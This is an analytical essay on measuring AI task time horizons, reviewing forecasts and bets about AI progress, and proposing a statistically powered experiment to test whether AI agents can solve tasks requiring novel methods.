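The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

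Even if time horizons are measured perfectly, equal proportional increases can require very different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

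### Wyeth's bet with Kokotajlo

In 2025, Cole Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, that no model would reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by 2027. Wyeth expected progress to stall between 4 and 16 hours because he thought longer tasks would require an AI to build a detailed understanding of a new problem as it worked.

Wyeth conceded in February 2026, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 included horizons below eight hours, but later models exceeded eight hours by a wide margin.

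Wyeth had started to change his mind before he lost the bet. In late 2025, he wrote that he had underestimated reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and had wrongly doubted that reinforcement learning would work so well with them. But he still saw no very convincing original insights from language models, and he thought agents were not very useful outside coding. He also warned that he might be changing his mind too much. After the bet, he considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he said the METR result was not the main reason. He kept some technical predictions, such as that it would be hard to get models to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

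So Wyeth gave up his forecast about pace, but he could keep his claim about insight because METR's tasks do not require insight.

### How other forecasts fared

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative and raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, though only four reliably.

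A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of Cotra's first range and well below the second guess. But METR has since changed its tasks, and it may still measure a higher figure for a model released this year. METR's staff also expected less. In an informal poll, ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts were also too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. The scored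 forecasts were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, so they don't show that the same forecasters underestimated AI's ability to invent methods.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) moved the project's forecasts much earlier. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company. That estimate is more relevant to novelty than a time horizon is, but AI can speed up research by doing the engineering while people supply the ideas.

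Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters err in the opposite direction, overestimating AI, when they apply benchmark results to real work. Using company records, Naam calculated that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap was expected, because METR's times are for people new to a project, who can take up to ten times as long as an expert. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

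Todd and Naam can both be right, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still overestimate how soon a company can hand over its work to AI.

### Why a longer horizon does not settle the question of novelty

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer scores them. A task can take a person eight hours because it needs a new idea or because it needs eight hours of ordinary programming, and both count the same in METR's time horizon.

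Before Wyeth lost, one sceptic who expected him to lose argued that where a person has to work out a new problem, a language model may be able to retrieve a solution to a similar one and adapt it. If so, the model's horizon could grow to months or even a year while it still solved only problems that people had already solved.

Long tasks also tend to split into shorter ones. Cotra notes that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a month of work on an online shop divides easily into parts such as a checkout page and a stock list. An agent that can reliably do each part may be able to complete the whole. Cotra's example of a task that might really take a year is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture, and such tasks are rare in software.

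The recent acceleration is also clearest in work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update included two tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is close to step 4 on the novelty scale and is also hard to check, so either the novelty or the difficulty of checking could explain the failure.

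Another METR experiment used a task whose results are easy to check. It gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun at its 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and other costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimates that people spend $2,500 per 1% improvement, or $10,000 for about 4%. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. These models could do many hours of ordinary engineering, yet they made little progress where competitors had already used most of the known ideas. Stronger models have come out since.

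### Tests that sceptics have proposed

Wyeth's test is to prove a genuine open conjecture. AI has done this several times, most famously with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *AI #196*, Zvi credits the November 2026 proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because the credit is shared, who had which idea is more open to dispute than for the spanning tree algorithm.

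A sceptic can reasonably reply that conjectures come with an exact goal, but this changes the claim. The obstacle is then unclear goals or the effort of checking, and novelty alone no longer explains the failures.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, suggests a different test in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He asks whether a model could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly. The film would not be in the training data, but discussing a film's plot is a familiar task. A model could pass without inventing anything, or fail because it is bad at following video.

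"Absent from the training data" is therefore too loose a condition. A useful test has to specify whether the particular case, the method or the question is absent.

### Models that have read only old text

One way to keep an idea out of a model's training data is to use only text written before anyone had the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model with a 1911 cutoff and testing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

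Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have tried something similar with programming. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931, when there were no electronic computers or programming languages. They then showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write others. It did far worse than a comparable model trained on modern web text. Most of its correct programs were one line long or made small changes to an example. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it could write the function that decoded it.

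This shows that a model can learn a little programming from the context without any public record of it, but not how much a missing record would limit a strong model. Far less text survives from before 1931 than the web now holds, so a model trained on the older text is weaker at many things besides programming. Later knowledge can also slip into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue.

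A later cutoff would suit software better. Researchers could train a model on text up to early 2024, before anyone had invented Muon, and give it the NanoGPT speedrun. They would know that Muon was absent from the training data, and they could test any rival method in minutes. They would have to remove all later text, including text written by newer models, and pay for a full training run. Using an existing model from 2024 would be much cheaper, but a failure might only mean that the model was old.

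### A test that varies four things

The experiments with rare languages varied the public record, the experiments with instruction files varied the documentation supplied, and the mathematical results were about novelty. A decisive test would vary all three in one set of tasks, along with how easily the results can be checked.

| Variable | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | A private library written for the test | A popular public library with the same functions |
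| Supplied documentation | Source code only | Source code and a full manual |
| Checkability | The agent sees no tests | The agent can run a good set of tests |
| Novelty | A published method solves the task | No published method solves it |

The first two rows are about tools and the last is about the solution, so a task can use a famous library and still need an unpublished method. Every version would include a specification complete enough that no unwritten knowledge is necessary. The researchers would score all solutions with a second set of tests that no agent sees.

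Researchers can change the first three variables without changing the task, which gives eight versions of each task. They can't do this with novelty, because a task that needs a new method is a different task from one that doesn't. They would therefore pair each novel task with a familiar one that takes people about as long. They should also match the paired tasks by kind of work, since OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code.

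To measure how long each task takes humans, the researchers would have several experts attempt it and would count the failures as well as the successes. If they counted only successes, a hard invention that one expert in five happened to find quickly would look like a short task. Tasks should take at least an hour, because human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for AI on tasks shorter than 30 minutes. Three experts on each of 186 tasks, at an average of eight hours and $150 an hour, would cost about $670,000.

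If new ideas also take people longer to find, matching tasks on the time people need removes that part of the difficulty, and the test measures only whether novelty is harder for AI than for people.

The novel tasks could come from engineers who have found a better method but have not yet published it, so that the researchers know a solution exists. The tasks would have to be new or private, and the agents would have no internet access. The AI companies would have to agree not to keep the text, because the next model might otherwise be trained on it. Before the first attempt, both sides would publish their predictions, the budget for each attempt and a rule that cheating counts as failure.

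### How many tasks it would take

Suppose that agents solve 70% of familiar tasks and 50% of novel ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

independent tasks in each group. The 0.6 and 0.4 are the average rates of success and failure, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With 93 familiar and 93 novel tasks in eight versions each, every agent would make 1,488 attempts. The number of tasks rises quickly for smaller effects. Telling 60% from 50% takes 388 per group.

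Testing the other three variables takes fewer tasks, because the agent attempts each task under both conditions. If the agent succeeded on 30% of tasks only with the manual and on 10% only without it, about 77 tasks in total would be enough to detect the manual's effect.

Running ten tasks ten times each does not give 100 independent results. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. More attempts at a task that it always solves add nothing. If it solves the middle third half the time, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is ρ = 2/3, and m tasks with k attempts each are worth

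mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. For ten tasks with ten attempts each, this is 100/7, or about 14. Even with unlimited attempts, ten tasks could never be worth more than 15. Repetition shows how reliable an agent is on those tasks, but only new tasks show whether the result holds for others. Tasks from the same project are also partly repeats, because they share code and tools, so the 93 in each group should come from many projects.

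### Why novelty is the hardest variable to rate

Researchers can create a private library, withhold a manual or hide the tests, but they cannot create novelty in this way. To show that a method is novel, they have to establish that it appears nowhere in the public record, which is hard because someone may have published it decades ago in another field under another name.

A task can also have more than one solution. The engineer who supplied the task may have invented a method without noticing that a textbook method would work. An agent that used the textbook method would seem to have passed a test of invention.

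Before any agent attempts a task, several specialists should therefore search the literature for every approach they can think of and then rate the task. The main analysis would use those ratings unchanged, whatever the agents did. Afterwards, other specialists could read the human and AI solutions without knowing which were which, and judge whether each method was new.

Mistakes would still make the effect of novelty look smaller than it is. If raters put one task in five in the wrong group, success rates of 70% and 50% would appear as 66% and 54%. The researchers would then need 261 tasks per group instead of 93.

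### What would count as a win

The two sides have to agree on thresholds, and the ones below are only suggestions. "AI fails" could mean a success rate of at most 10%.

| Result | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Agents solve most familiar tasks and under 10% of novel ones, with or without tests | Supported | Supported |
| Agents solve 70% of familiar tasks and 50% of novel ones | Refuted | Supported |
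| Agents solve most tasks when they can run tests and few when they can't, whatever the novelty | Refuted | Not supported |
| Agents solve familiar and novel tasks equally often, to within a few points | Refuted | Refuted, as far as it concerns novelty |

The table covers novelty, and the researchers would use the same rules to judge the public record and supplied documentation separately. The strong form could hold for some of these and not others. Someone who believes it only about inventions should say so before the test, so that agents doing well with an unfamiliar library would not count against that view.

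The strong form is much easier to refute than the weak form. If agents solved even 20 of the 93 novel tasks, their true success rate on such tasks would almost certainly be above 10%. To refute the weak form's claim about novelty, a study would have to show that agents solve familiar and novel tasks almost equally often. With 93 tasks per group, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 tasks per group. A small study that found no difference would therefore not refute the weak form.
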